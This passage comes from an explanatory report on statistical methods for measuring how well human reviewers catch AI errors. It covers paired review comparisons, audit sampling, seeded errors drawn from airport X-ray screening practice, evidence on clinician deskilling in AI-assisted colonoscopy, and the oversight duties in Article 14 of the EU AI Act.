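Here are invented results for 400 cases in which the AI was wrong.

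| | Narrowed review caught it | Narrowed review missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Full review caught it | 190 | 50 |
| Full review missed it | 30 | 130 |

Full review caught 60% of the errors and narrowed review caught 55%. The five-percentage-point difference has a 95% margin of about 4.4 points, so the true loss is probably between 0.6 and 9.4 points. The same catch rates from two separate sets of 400 errors would have a margin of 6.8 points, too wide to establish any loss. Using the same cases for both forms of review narrows the margin because some errors are hard to notice in either form. The real margin would be wider if only a few reviewers took part, since one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

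Before seeing the results, the team should decide how much accuracy it would give up to save time, as the MASAI researchers did when they set a 20% margin for interval cancers.

The comparison needs plenty of cases where the AI was wrong. A random sample of 200 cases with a 5% error rate contains only about ten errors, and a 60% catch rate measured on ten errors has a margin of error of about 30 points. With 100 errors, the margin is just under ten points. The team can add known errors to reach that number, but reviewers who see many errors may become more alert than usual. Cases where the AI was right need a separate score because a design can also lead reviewers to reject good work.

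### Auditing what nobody saw

Once the narrowed review is in use, the team has to estimate how many errors the software accepts. It can do this by reviewing a random sample of the accepted cases in full.

Suppose the sample contains no errors. If a share p of all accepted cases is wrong, the chance of drawing n cases without a single error is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

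(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a check of 300 cases finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. There could still be about 10,000 errors in a million accepted cases.

When the sample contains errors, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sample's error rate and n is its size. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, 7.6% of the verdicts that software accepted were wrong. A sample of 200 from a long stream with that error rate would contain about 15 errors and have a margin of about 3.7 percentage points, so a team could say only that the rate was roughly between 4% and 11%. Reducing the margin to one point would take a sample of about 2,700.

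Samples this size are enough to notice a common problem, but rare and serious errors require far more work.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Cases to check, if none is wrong | Time at two minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the sample contains no errors. A single error raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would have to check about 470 cases instead of 300 to keep the limit below 1%. A stream that meets the standard can also fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors.

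The audit also depends on the auditors noticing the errors in their sample. If they notice half, a sample of 300 with no reported errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%. Auditors should therefore have more time and context than ordinary reviewers, and they should not see the AI's confidence score.

A team can use its time better by sampling the most consequential cases more heavily. Suppose software accepts 10,000 entries in medical records, of which 500 are drug doses. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 doses, and finding no errors in 15 is consistent with an error rate of up to 18%. Checking all 500 doses and sampling the rest separately would be better. The team can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the accepted entries.

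### Planting known errors

A team can measure how many errors reviewers miss in the cases they see by placing known faults, called *seeded errors*, among the real cases. An audit of accepted cases doesn't measure this.

Airports have the most experience with this method. The prevalence effect is particularly dangerous there because real bombs and guns are extremely rare in luggage. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn whether they noticed it, and the software records their *hit rate*, the share of these fake threats they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate is too low to retrain and pass a test before they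 return to work.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate the realism of 600 images from a European airport where screeners had detected 88% of the fictional threats. The sample deliberately included extra images in which the threat had been missed. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that 34% of images looked unrealistic. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for those with a bag or suitcase. In some unrealistic images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse.

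Unrealistic images are probably easier to detect, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate is likely higher than the share of real threats screeners would find. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher hit rates also do better on a certification test.

The results are useful only if someone collects them. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that airports had failed to submit complete results to the national database in every year it examined. The missing results made it harder for the Transportation Security Administration to use the data to improve training.

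There is much less evidence on seeded errors in the review of AI output. The closest example is Anthropic's test with planted commands, but each tester took part in a staged session instead of an ongoing programme. Epping and colleagues similarly mixed practice images with unlabelled blood cells, but mainly to train people and correct their estimates.

The airport results suggest that a team should take its seeded errors from real mistakes that an earlier review missed, and place them in cases where they could plausibly occur. An absurd error would mostly test whether reviewers were paying attention. Reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not which cases contain them. The software must remove each planted error after the review, so that a planted bug never reaches customers and a planted command never runs.

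Suppose each of four code reviewers receives one seeded error every morning for 20 mornings, or 80 errors in total. If they catch 80% of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. For a single reviewer with 20 errors, it is about 18 points, which is too wide to judge that person fairly after a month. At ten minutes per change, reviewing the seeded cases takes about 13 hours of the team's time.

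Seeded errors and audits together give an estimate of the catch rate. In the invented example at the start of the report, software sent reviewers 1,500 of 10,000 cases, and they caught 240 errors. If they notice 80% of seeded errors, about 300 real errors probably reached them. An audit of 300 of the 8,500 cases the software accepted finds seven errors, which suggests about 200 errors among those 8,500. The estimated catch rate is 240 out of about 500, or 48%.

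That estimate is rough, because the audit is consistent with about 80 to 400 unreviewed errors. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere between 34% and 63%, even if the 80% is exact. Auditing 1,200 cases and finding 28 errors would narrow the range to between 41% and 56%. The estimate also assumes that people notice real errors as often as seeded ones, which is doubtful for kinds of error the team has never discovered.

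### Repeating the tests

A new model can change both which cases reach people and what kinds of error those cases contain. The team can first run saved cases with known errors through the new system and count how many it would send to a person, which takes no reviewer time. If that number falls, the team should adjust the routing before it tests reviewers again. The team should also regularly add cases from recent audits and complaints, because a new model may avoid all the old mistakes while making new ones.

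The team also has reason to repeat the tests when new reviewers join and as reviewers gain experience, because help that newcomers need can stop being useful with practice. It can put a small random share of cases, say one in 50, through both kinds of review indefinitely, to compare the two under current conditions.

### Whether people lose their unaided skill

A permanent comparison depends on how well reviewers do the full review, and they may get worse at it if they usually work with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer.

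*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen and ran only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

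Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an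 unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the loss of skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study.

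A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

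| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

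The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may cause a loss that disappears once people work without it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to reviewers who handle most cases with AI and a few without.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

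The Polish data show how a loss of skill could distort a comparison between narrowed and full review. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it, so a comparison of only the later figures would favour AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may have come from worse performance in the group without AI. A team should therefore measure how well reviewers perform unaided before it introduces a narrowed review, and keep those results as a second baseline. It can later test the same reviewers without AI on new cases of similar difficulty and compare the results.

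All of this evidence comes from people searching live images of the bowel, so the effect on people who check text or code could be larger or smaller.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include certain uses in education, asylum and criminal justice, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

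- understand its abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

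The article does not set a minimum catch rate or prescribe a test of whether reviewers notice errors. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on the AI despite warnings.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law also puts the duty on the wrong organisation. The company that provides a system must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but over-reliance happens at the organisation that uses the system, where working conditions and incentives also matter. A separate article requires that organisation to assign competent people to oversight but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on an AI system requires knowing the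 right decision. Seeded errors would partly solve this, since the organisation knows the right answers in advance.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The July 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

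One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Companies that follow these standards can presume they meet the law's requirements. Only one standard, on quality management, has appeared, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would give companies a firmer basis for deciding what effective oversight requires.
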